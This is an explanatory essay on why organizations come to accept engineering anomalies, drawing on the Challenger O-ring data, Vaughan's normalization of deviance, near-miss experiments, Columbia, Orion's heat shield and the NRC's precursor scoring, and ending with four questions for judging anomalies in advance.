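The argument on the telephone depended on two flights, one cold and one warm, and both had blow-by. Adding the other five flights with field-joint damage would not have helped much. Their joint temperatures were 57, 58, 63, 70 and 70 °F, so the damage appears scattered across the whole range.

The Commission plotted these seven flights and then made a second plot that included the flights without damage. The second plot looks completely different, because every undamaged flight had launched at 66 °F or above. A table in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure for the National Space Transportation* lists the 23 flights whose boosters came back. Below 66 °F, four out of four had damage in a field joint. At 66 °F and above, three out of 19 did. If temperature made no difference,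 the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{23}{4}} = \frac{35}{8{,}855} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The stronger leak check does not explain this. NASA had used it on the field joints of the last 15 of these flights. All four of the cold flights in that group had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones, a difference that would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time.

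Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, did the full analysis. They used logistic regression, which relates the probability $p$ of damage to the joint temperature $t$ by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta t.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps $p$ between 0 and 1 at any temperature. The analyst picks the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded damage most probable. A negative $\beta$ means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and Dalal and his coauthors found strong evidence of this. They put the risk of a catastrophic failure in a field joint at 13 percent or more at 31 °F, and about 2 percent at 60 °F. Waiting for a 60 °F day would have removed most of the risk, but 2 percent is still twice the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 for losing a shuttle from any cause.

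The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit published a similar model of ring erosion. For a leak check at 200 psi, its coefficients are $\alpha$ = 8.3 and $\beta$ = −0.17, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of erosion by about 19 percent. The model predicts erosion in 1 percent of primary rings at 75 °F, 33 percent at 53 °F and 95 percent at 31 °F. Leak-check pressure had no significant effect once the model included temperature.

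The prediction for 31 °F is an extrapolation, since the coldest earlier launch was 22 degrees warmer. The committee's 90 percent interval around the 95 percent estimate runs from about 50 to 100 percent. Even that range assumes the curve keeps its shape in the cold, which the data can't confirm. The curve would understate the danger if the rings stopped sealing altogether below some temperature, and overstate it if gas pressure still pushed cold rings into place.

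Erosion leads to the loss of a shuttle only after several more steps, because gas must also get past the primary ring and then the secondary one. No secondary ring had ever failed, so the committee had no data for the last step. It assumed that one in four eroded secondary rings would fail and calculated an interval of 1 to 12 percent for the risk to the flight. It offered the calculation only to illustrate the method.

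The regression is therefore much better evidence that cold mattered than of how large the risk was at 31 °F. Even the evidence that cold mattered calls for some caution, because the analysts already knew which variable to look at. Someone who tested 20 irrelevant variables would have about an 8 percent chance of finding one that matched the damage as closely as temperature does. But temperature was not an arbitrary choice, because Thiokol's own test had shown months before the launch that cold rubber was slow to spring back. Together with the flight record, that was ample reason to wait a day or two.

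### Was it a bad chart?

Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers' charts in his book *Visual Explanations*. None of the 13 charts showed temperature against damage for all the flights, and they left out the temperatures for 22 of the 24 launches. Vice's *Could better data design have prevented Challenger* explains that they also listed the rings' history by launch date instead of temperature. Tufte drew the scatterplot he thought the engineers should have made, with a damage score for each flight, and claimed that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch. Textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Data Visualization* have brought his criticism into statistics teaching.

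Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn this chart, because they knew the ring temperatures for only two earlier launches, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at every launch, along with other data, and had received none of it. Even air temperatures would not have been enough, since the air was 64 °F when 51-C took off with its rings at 53 °F. Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing the two kinds of temperature on one axis.

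It also argues that Tufte plotted the wrong kind of damage. His score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all, and blow-by was the relevant evidence for that. This objection is right about what they feared, but goes too far if it means that erosion was irrelevant. In the data that the committee analyzed, gas got past 29 percent of the field-joint rings that had eroded and fewer than 2 percent of those that hadn't. A chart of blow-by alone would have shown it on only two flights, which is roughly the comparison that failed to persuade NASA.

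Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but he and his coauthors have the better case about blame. The engineers couldn't plot data that nobody had sent them, and they did recommend against launching. Tufte is right that the undamaged flights were the missing evidence. It is harder to say whether that evidence would have changed the decision, because Mulloy could still have answered that one of the two rings had always sealed in the end.

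## Why competent people accept anomalies: organizational and psychological explanations

Even with a better chart on the night of January 27, 1986, NASA would have had to reverse years of earlier decisions to stop the launch. It had already accepted damaged O-rings many times, usually after competent engineers had reviewed the damage. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) gives the best-known explanation and made the idea of "normalization of deviance" famous.

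### How each acceptance became the next standard

Vaughan found that NASA went through the same five steps each time the booster joint misbehaved:

1. A test or a flight gives a signal of potential danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. NASA launches the shuttle.

The weak point is the third step. Engineers compare the new damage with whatever officials accepted last time, so the standard moves a little in every round without anyone deciding to move it the whole way.

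NASA's standard for the O-rings drifted in the kind of damage it accepted, not in the depth of the burns. Between early 1984 and mid-1985, it went from allowing no erosion to allowing limited erosion, then gas passing a primary ring, and finally gas burning a secondary ring, the backup seal. If asked in 1981 to approve gas eroding the backup seal, the reviewers would very probably have refused, but nobody ever put the question to them that way.

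Vaughan thinks the engineers stayed calm because of the pattern in which signals reached them. A signal was mixed if a flight with little or no damage followed a damaged one, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the fault. It was weak if the damage exceeded what they had come to accept but occurred in circumstances so unusual that they didn't expect a repeat. Mulloy's explanation of the ring on 51-B, that it had probably never been able to seal, fits this description. Signals became routine when damage appeared so often that it looked like part of how the machine worked.

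Vaughan's scheme seems to cover almost any pattern of damage, since rare damage counts as a weak signal, intermittent damage as a mixed one and frequent damage as a routine one. But NASA did ground the shuttle for some faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, and Vaughan explains that these were clear threats. Her theory therefore predicts that an organization will stop for a fault that obviously leads to disaster and carry on with one that the machine seems to tolerate. The O-rings fit this prediction only in part. NASA had stated in writing that a failed joint could destroy the shuttle, so its engineers knew the fault could lead to disaster but misjudged how likely that was.

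Vaughan also describes two conditions that kept the cycle going. One is what she calls a culture of production. NASA had once been a purely technical organization, but decisions by the White House and Congress made cost and schedule part of everybody's job. NASA needed to meet its launch dates to secure its funding each year. It would delay a flight to fix a clear threat, but not to investigate an ambiguous one at length. People who had followed every rule also felt they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

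The other condition is structural secrecy, "the way that organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness". Flight readiness reviews had four levels, and anyone could raise objections, but the upper levels relied on the project engineers' own analysis. NASA's internal safety office depended on NASA for money and couldn't run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. Information could get lost in this arrangement without anyone hiding it, as when an 18-page analysis of the cold-weather damage reached headquarters as a one-page chart.

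Vaughan told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*) that the launch "resulted from NASA's institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". She denies that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broke NASA's rules in order to launch. The view she rejects is often called the "amoral calculator" model. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the view that decision-makers weigh the costs and benefits of violating a safety norm and go ahead if the benefits are larger.

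Her argument about gambling is stronger than her argument about rule-breaking, since there is little sign that anyone who approved the launch thought it likely to kill the crew. This doesn't clear the managers completely, because someone can avoid knowingly gambling by never finding out the odds. Mulloy waived the launch constraint flight after flight before the tests that might have revealed the risk were finished.

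### Managers, safety margins and complexity

The Presidential Commission put more of the blame on individual managers and poor communication. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) quotes the Commission's conclusion that if the people who decided to launch "had known all the facts", they would very probably have decided otherwise. The unreported constraint and the one-page chart support this conclusion. But poor communication explains only why some officials knew too little, not why those who did know kept launching. The managers at Marshall knew more about the joint than headquarters did, yet they were among the most comfortable with it. And no one at headquarters stopped the flights even after the detailed briefing of August 1985.

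Roger Boisjoly blamed the managers more directly. He came to regard the launch decision as unethical and thought that Thiokol's managers had given in to pressure from NASA, their customer. He and Vaughan partly describe different periods. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly criticized a position that Thiokol as a whole had accepted, which is close to Vaughan's account. By the eve of the launch, he and several other engineers no longer shared that position, and four managers overruled them. Vaughan's theory explains well why the managers found the engineers' case weak, but Boisjoly's account better explains why the managers' view prevailed. They had the authority to decide and a customer who wanted to fly.

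William Starbuck and Frances Milliken offered another explanation in *Challenger: Fine-tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). They argued that success itself makes organizations less safe, because managers begin to see unused safety margins as waste and trim them. Suppose that a structure starts out twice as strong as it needs to be, and that managers trim its strength by 5 percent after each success. (These numbers are invented.) After $n$ successes, the ratio of strength to load is

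$$m = 2 \times 0.95^{\,n},$$

which falls below 1 at the fourteenth trim. Each cut is small, and all the earlier ones have worked. Unless the managers have some other way to find the limit, they will find it by going past it.

This explanation fits NASA's staffing better than its O-rings. The agency cut its safety workforce while increasing the number of flights, and it did something similar in the 1990s. But nobody had trimmed the margin in the booster joint, which had never worked as its designers intended. The stronger leak check, which blew holes in the putty, was an attempt to make the joint safer.

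The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have disasters however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the instruments gave the operators contradictory readings. Barkett and colleagues explain that the operators' training covered expected anomalies, but not the combination that occurred.

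Challenger is a poor example of Perrow's theory. The shuttle was tightly coupled, since nobody could do anything once the joint was burning through, but the disaster began with one part, which NASA had listed as critical and engineers had worried about for years. Columbia fits somewhat better because foam from the tank damaged the orbiter, though NASA had been photographing foam loss for two decades. Perrow's theory is more useful for explaining the background to both accidents. The shuttle was so complex that many parts showed anomalies on every mission, and engineers could not investigate them all equally thoroughly.

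Of these accounts, Vaughan's best explains the years before Challenger, but it doesn't fit every disaster. At Tacoma, the engineers were still trying to stop the bridge's motion when it fell, and their main mistake was misunderstanding the physics. The decision to dive again after the loud bang on Titan seems more like one man taking a chance than an organization gradually changing its standards.

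Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The process is therefore probably common, which makes it a weaker predictor of disaster, because many organizations may have the same habits and never suffer one. Barkett and colleagues say their own three cases (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX) show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

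### Experiments on near misses

Vaughan's engineers worked in a large hierarchy with tight budgets and a long history of earlier decisions. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University studied whether people become less careful after a near miss even without these conditions. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they first asked people to rate a project manager after reading about decisions that led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Those who read about the near miss rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students.

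In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one of them, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data, but only one group's version included a last paragraph about a near miss. People who knew about the near miss chose the riskier option more often.

That could be sensible, because surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small. Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation didn't fit well. People who had read about the near miss felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely failure was. Someone who still thinks failure is as likely as before has no new reason to take the risk.

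Unlike the participants in the experiments, NASA's managers had no reliable estimate of the risk, so their safe flights did justify a little more confidence. The experiments suggest that the managers would have felt safer than the evidence warranted, but can't show by how much.

How people interpret a near miss also affects the risks they take afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used stories about a house, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw the earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier choices. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and made people more willing to protect themselves. In *Crisis Response Journal*, the researchers call the first kind a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one, and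 point out that nearly every near miss can be interpreted either way.

The O-rings from 51-C are a good example. Thiokol's engineers took the heated secondary ring as proof that the backup worked, so they treated the flight as a resilient near miss. They could have said, just as accurately, that the primary seal had failed and only one ring was left between the gas and the outside. Only that description would have made anyone want to stop flying.

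Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the finding to hurricanes in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found the effect again in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, which compared people who knew of a harmless near miss, people who knew of one that had left obvious damage, and people who knew of none. The first group was the least likely to take protective measures. They didn't like risk any more than the others did, but they were more optimistic, which accounted for at least part of the difference.

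Another team got a different result. Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, combined seven experiments in which 841 students in Australia and Britain played a computer game. In each of 400 rounds, a player chose a house in one of three villages and earned points. One village was safe. Of the other two, one had rare disasters that hit about 90 percent of its houses, and the other had frequent disasters that hit about 9 percent. The risk to any one house was the same in both. The researchers recorded how much the share of players who moved house rose after each event:

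| What happened | Rare, large disasters | Frequent, small disasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The player's own house was hit | +53 points | +45 points |
| Only neighbors' houses were hit | +14 points | +8 points |

A near miss made players slightly more cautious, not less. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dillon and Tinsley. The players saw the blackened houses next door, which makes this look like a vulnerable near miss, and the screen showed the true odds throughout.

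Moving house was also a loose measure of caution, since a player who moved within a risky village faced exactly the same danger as before. After their first direct hit, 474 of 681 players moved, but only about four in ten of those went to the safe village. Some soon went back to the risky ones, and 261 players were hit at least three times. (Going back was not always foolish. In half of the rounds, the safe village paid almost exactly the same on average.)

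On balance, the experiments make Vaughan's account more plausible. People can become less careful after a near miss even when they have no launch schedule or boss, so an organization doesn't have to create the tendency. But it can turn one person's relief into a written precedent that others rely on. The evidence is fairly thin, because one team did most of the research on whether near misses lead to riskier choices, largely by having people react to written scenarios.

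### Columbia as a test of the cure

If people normalize anomalies because they don't realize they are doing it, pointing it out might be enough to stop them. In 1986, the Presidential Commission publicly reported that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat a violation of a design requirement as an acceptable flight risk, and it called NASA's safety program "silent".

After the Challenger disaster, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint and getting it ready to fly again, and no booster destroyed another shuttle. The managers responsible for the decision to launch Challenger moved to other jobs or retired early. Engineers gained access to every level of the flight readiness review, and the agency set up a system to record and track anomalies. In 1988, Richard Truly, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, said that NASA would always have to treat the shuttle as a test program.

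In September 2001, a senior NASA official told Congress that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five and that five-minute launch windows were becoming routine. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the old practices, including inadequate concern over unexpected behavior, had returned before Columbia's last flight.

Vaughan gives several reasons why the reforms did not last. The new headquarters safety office never got the direct authority the Commission recommended, and the safety offices at NASA's centers got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. The shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade, while the International Space Station added pressure to launch on time. Every safe return also made the cuts look reasonable, much as Starbuck and Milliken would have expected.

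NASA replaced the managers responsible for Challenger, and their successors made a similar mistake with Columbia, which is strong evidence against blaming particular managers. It is weaker evidence against the "amoral calculator" explanation, because new managers with the same budget and deadlines might make the same calculation. The board also found that Columbia's managers had used an informal chain of command outside NASA's rules, which Vaughan acknowledges was not true of Challenger, so strict obedience to procedure cannot be the whole explanation.

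Safety may have improved between the accidents. NASA lost Challenger on its 25th flight and Columbia 88 flights later, so the second wait was 3.5 times as long as the first. But if the risk per flight never changed, the chance of a second wait at least that long is about

$$\frac{1}{1+3.5} \approx 22\%.$$

The record doesn't show whether the reforms led to a real improvement. Vaughan warns that looking back after the Columbia accident makes it easy to miss the accidents that the reforms prevented.

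The Columbia accident was not a proper test of Vaughan's own remedy either. The Commission had described the symptoms and blamed mostly individuals and procedures, so NASA fixed procedures. Vaughan's book came out eight years after the shuttle had returned to flight. By then the reforms had led many people at NASA to believe that so much had changed that they had nothing left to learn from Challenger. Some still thought so while the board was investigating Columbia. After the board's report came out, a woman at a NASA luncheon told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine.

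The board's report used Vaughan's term and demanded changes to NASA's structure and culture. NASA set up an engineering center to re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless, which addressed the problem directly. Its attempt to change the culture was less promising. In December 2003, it gave bidders three weeks to submit proposals, then extended the deadline by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for the planned return to flight. The company that won the contract surveyed employees, and 40 percent replied. It then proposed to train managers to listen and encourage engineers to speak up, close to what the Presidential Commission had recommended in 1986.

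The shuttle flew 22 more missions, all safely, before NASA retired it in 2011. Even if the risk had stayed at one loss in 88 flights, the chance of 22 safe missions in a row would have been 78 percent.

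## Telling dangerous anomalies from harmless ones without hindsight

Most of the anomalies that NASA's new engineering center set out to re-examine after Columbia were probably harmless. People remember the O-rings and the ripples at Tacoma because of the disasters that followed. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge also moved in the wind, but few people have heard about it because the bridge never fell. Someone who studies only the anomalies that preceded disasters can't tell whether they looked any different from the thousands that proved harmless.

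### Knowing how the story ends

Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes this worse. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In one experiment, people read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas that could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told four groups how the conflict had ended, giving each a different outcome, and told a fifth group nothing. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given only the background. People gave a higher probability to whichever outcome they had been told was true, even when it was false.

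People who knew the outcome also changed their minds about which facts mattered, and were mostly unaware that this knowledge had affected them. This is a particular problem for anyone reading about Challenger, because the temperature now seems obviously important. In 1985 it was one of several suspected causes, along with the leak check and the new putty. Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that a book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his work. The book showed how people blamed the Navy's commander for missing signals that had been "buried in noise" before the attack.

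The original experiments on hindsight bias may be less reliable than their fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, including a preregistered study from 2025. But even a reader with no hindsight bias would be misled by looking only at famous cases.

### Fifty false alarms

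Suppose that a program has 500 open anomalies, and that two of them will kill people if nobody acts. A review board catches 90 percent of the lethal ones and wrongly flags only 10 percent of the rest. On average it flags

$$0.9 \times 2 = 1.8 \text{ lethal anomalies and } 0.1 \times 498 = 49.8 \text{ harmless ones.}$$

Only 3.5 percent of the flagged anomalies are lethal. A manager who ignores every flag will be right about more than 96 percent of them, and that experience will support the view that the board worries too much. The board also has a 19 percent chance of missing at least one of the two lethal anomalies.

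A second review helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. With the same error rates, it would cut the 52 or so flagged anomalies to about 1.6 lethal and 5 harmless ones, or about one lethal anomaly in four. But the two reviews together would catch only 81 percent of the lethal anomalies. The second review adds little if it repeats the reasoning of the first, as the upper levels of NASA's flight readiness reviews tended to do.

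NASA kept a Critical Items List of space shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or ruin its mission. NASA policy forbade flying with such parts, so each one needed a waiver, backed by a written "retention rationale". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items in the two most serious categories, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

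A part can be classed as a critical item even when it is working perfectly, so the label doesn't indicate an anomaly. It also applies to thousands of parts, so managers can't use it to decide which one needs attention now. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that NASA used its rationales for retaining critical items to justify accepting existing designs, with little emphasis on creative ways to eliminate the possible failures.

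Nobody could ground the shuttle for each of 50 false alarms. It is much more reasonable to test each alarm with a cheap experiment and save the expensive responses for the few that still look bad.

### Orion's heat shield

NASA recently had to make such a decision in public. In December 2022, the Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon. The outer material of its heat shield, Avcoat, should char and wear away gradually during reentry, but chunks of char had broken off. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reports unexpected melting and erosion of the bolts between the crew module and the service module, and 24 anomalies in how the capsule distributed its electrical power.

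NASA traced the lost char to trapped gas. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and then entered again. The heating eased between the two dips, but heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas. Most of the material was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built until the Avcoat cracked.

Before the flight, engineers had tried to reproduce a skip entry on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than Orion went on to experience. The higher heat quickly formed a permeable char that let the gas escape, while the milder heat of the real entry formed char more slowly and still produced gas. The flight's heating was below the tested range, where people rarely think to look for danger.

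The evidence for this explanation was good. A few areas of the shield had been permeable from the start, and none of them cracked or lost char. Engineers ran 121 tests after the flight and reproduced the cracking once they improved the test facility to match the real heating. An outside team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, spent three months reviewing the work and agreed on the cause.

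NASA decided to fly four astronauts on Artemis II with the heat shield it already had, but to change the reentry. Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026) reports that the agency cut the distance between entry and splashdown from 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700 so the shield would spend less time in the troublesome conditions. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reports that some people were concerned the shield would not hold up.

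Orion's case resembled Challenger's. A part had behaved in a way its designers hadn't intended, and NASA proposed to fly it again based on an analysis. NASA also treated survival as evidence of safety, pointing out that a crew on Artemis I would have been safe. But NASA launched Challenger in colder weather than any earlier shuttle flight, without having tested whether a cold O-ring would seal in an opening joint. With Orion, it had reproduced the fault in a laboratory and was moving away from the conditions that caused it. Nobody had flown the new reentry, though, so its safety depended on the explanation being right.

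Orion splashed down safely on April 10, 2026. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost fewer and smaller pieces of char than on Artemis I, consistent with the ground tests. In October, NASA announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. That analysis found nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026).

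A safe landing by itself is weak evidence that the flight was low-risk, because a crew facing a 1 in 20 risk of death would still come home 95 times out of 100.

The char is better evidence, because NASA had predicted that the shorter entry would reduce the loss. If its explanation had been badly wrong, there would have been no particular reason for the number of spots to fall from 103 to nine. Still, this is one comparison between two shields, and it doesn't show how close either came to failing. The space analyst Ken Kremer said in WFTV's *Artemis II data analysis underway as NASA eyes next moon mission* (2026), "Looks great, but that's not sufficient." Engineers were still taking samples from the shield in October. NASA also isn't treating one good flight as a reason to keep the old design. It has made the Avcoat more permeable for Artemis III, and the new shield will need its own tests.

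### Scoring the protection that was left

The nuclear industry has a method for ranking anomalies before any of them leads to a disaster. In 1978, a committee reviewing the first large study of reactor risk recommended analyzing precursors as they appeared. In the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started the Accident Sequence Precursor program to do this (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

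Analysts start with an event tree, a diagram of how an accident could develop, which branches wherever a protection could work or fail. They mark whatever really failed as failed. Then they calculate how likely it was that the remaining protections would have failed too:

$$P(\text{core damage}\mid\text{event}) \approx \sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{j} P(\text{protection } j \text{ fails}).$$

The method multiplies the failure rates of the remaining protections on each path from the event to a damaged reactor core, then adds the results for all such paths. A protection that worked during the event still gets its usual failure rate, so the method doesn't count survival as proof of safety.

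Sometimes a backup is broken but no emergency happens. The added risk is then roughly

$$\Delta P \approx \lambda\,T\,q,$$

where $\lambda$ is how often emergencies that need the backup occur, $T$ is how long it was broken and $q$ is the chance that everything else fails as well. Suppose a pump is out of order for a month, the plant needs it once every two years, and the other protections fail one time in 1,000. The score is $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times 0.001$, or about 4 in 100,000.

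Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event is generally a precursor at 1 in a million, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant one at 1 in 1,000. The broken pump would be a precursor but not an important one.

The precursor program deals with the false-alarm problem quite well. For its first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) went through about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They picked 529 for detailed review, found 169 precursors, and rated 52 of them significant. About five significant precursors a year for the whole country is few enough to investigate each one properly.

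### Davis-Besse, 18 months before Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut the feedwater to one of its steam generators. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened repeatedly and then stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency cooling water. After about 20 minutes they realized that the valve was open, so they closed a second valve behind it, and the core was undamaged.

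The plant had been running at only 9 percent of full power, so there was much less heat to remove than usual. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, says in *A Little Background* that afterward an engineer named Kelly at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, wanted to warn its other customers. A colleague replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out OK. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the head of emergency core cooling, sent a stronger memo. He wrote that at full power the core would quite possibly, and even probably, have been uncovered.

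On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, which was running at 97 percent power. Operators again cut back the emergency cooling, but this time the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. According to an NRC memo, Denton's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* (1980), newspapers were reporting by July that the company's internal analyses of Davis-Besse might have made a difference if plant operators had received them in time.

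The NRC's table of significant precursors gives the Davis-Besse event a score of 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic might look like this. Suppose that operators fail to close the second valve in time once in 20 such events, and that emergency cooling fails once in 50. (Both numbers are invented, and the real calculation has more paths.) The score is

$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001.$$

But the second number is too low if the stuck valve itself leads operators to shut off the cooling. The valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. As steam escaped there, water rose into the tank, so its gauge showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it. If this reading misleads operators half the time, the same formula gives $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, which is 25 times higher.

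So the score is only as good as the model of the accident. Dunn had no event tree, but he understood what the operators had done and what would have happened at full power, which was more useful in this case than a score.

The NRC's score was also assigned in hindsight, since the program did not exist in 1977. Even the score would not have singled out the stuck valve, which ties for the lowest of the eight significant precursors the table lists for that year. Two months later, both emergency feedwater pumps at the same plant were found to be inoperable, and that event scored 30 times higher. The method would have put the stuck valve on a short list, but someone would still have had to read the list and ask what would happen if the valve stuck at full power.

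Some events don't fit any tree. Sattison reports that for 1990 the program identified 28 precursors and another 53 events that were potentially significant but impractical to analyze or too poorly documented. When analysts can't place a noteworthy event on the model, he sensibly takes that as a sign that the model may be inadequate.

The scores are also more reliable as a ranking than as probabilities. Minarick and Kukielka estimated that severe core damage had occurred 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of that estimate, and the preface warns that the figure could be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high. When the NRC circulated the report, an official stressed in Novak's *Board Notification (BN-82-75)* (1982) that the report did not represent the agency's position. He also thought that changes already required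 at reactors should remove about 85 percent of the risk.

Even a rough score would have been useful at NASA. On mission 51-C, in January 1985, gas got past the primary O-ring in two field joints, leaving only the secondary ring to seal each one. If managers had been 99 percent sure that a secondary ring would hold, the score for one such joint would have been 1 in 100, ten times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor. The second joint would have roughly doubled it. They could have calculated this without knowing anything about the effect of temperature.

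### Which tiles matter most

The same kind of reasoning can rank parts before any of them fails. After Challenger, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analyzed the shuttle's thousands of black heat-shielding tiles. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), they followed a chain of events. Debris or a weak bond causes the orbiter to lose a tile, neighboring tiles may follow, heat burns through the metal skin, and the damage disables something the crew needs to get home. In simplified form, the risk from each zone of the orbiter is

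$$P(\text{tile lost}) \times P(\text{burn-through}\mid\text{tile lost}) \times P(\text{orbiter lost}\mid\text{burn-through}).$$

They found that 15 percent of the tiles accounted for about 85 percent of the risk, so a tile in that group was on average about 32 times as dangerous as one outside it. Some of the riskiest tiles were not in the hottest places, because the risk also depended on what lay under the skin and how likely debris was to hit the tile. An inspector who only counted damaged tiles, or checked the hottest ones first, would have missed these differences in risk.

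Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended that NASA check the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforce the fuel tank and booster insulation that could break off and hit those tiles. They calculated that such improvements could cut the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure by about 70 percent.

Nine years later, foam insulation from the tank destroyed Columbia. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had identified the right hazard in advance, but their analysis covered only tiles, and the foam hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. Their remedy might still have helped, because it was meant to keep the foam on the tank.

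### Four questions to ask beforehand

These methods, together with the earlier cases, suggest four questions that people can answer before they know the outcome:

1. **Was an expectation violated?** The comparison should be with the original design or theory, not with the damage that people accepted last time.
2. **Is the cause known?** A plausible story isn't enough. A good explanation lets engineers produce the fault, or predict where it won't occur, as NASA's did with the permeable parts of Orion's shield.
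3. **Is the next use inside the tested range?** This includes time, temperature and the condition of the equipment, and a milder test can be outside the range too.
4. **What protection remained?** People should count only protections that would still work given what had already failed.

The answers below use only what people knew, or could have found out, at the time:

| Case | Expectation violated? | Cause known? | Next use inside the tested range? | Protection left |
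| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O-rings, eve of Challenger's launch | Yes | Partly | No, far colder | A second ring that NASA had formally stopped counting |
| Foam, after STS-112 | Yes | No | Unknown, since pieces varied in size and path | A wing that nobody had tested against large pieces of foam |
| Fialuridine, before the 24-week trial | Apparently not | Disputed | No, six times as long | Stopping the drug, if the harm was reversible |
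| Titan, after dive 80 | Yes | No | Depth yes, condition of the hull no | None |
| Davis-Besse, after September 1977 | Yes | Yes | No, full power | Operators, and cooling they had already shut off once |
| Orion, before Artemis II | Yes | Yes, with good evidence | On the ground yes, in flight no | Some, but the margin was uncertain |

No single question is enough to identify every dangerous anomaly. Doctors who asked only the first would have missed the danger of fialuridine, because they expected flares, but the third would have revealed it. Davis-Besse would have looked safe under the second, because engineers there understood the fault well, but the company did not act on it.

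The questions also produce false alarms. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge would have done badly on the first two in 1940, and Orion does not pass all of them either. A bad answer is therefore a reason to investigate or add protection, and only sometimes a reason to stop. Stopping makes most sense when the cause is unknown, the next use is outside the tested range, and little protection is left, as with the O-rings.

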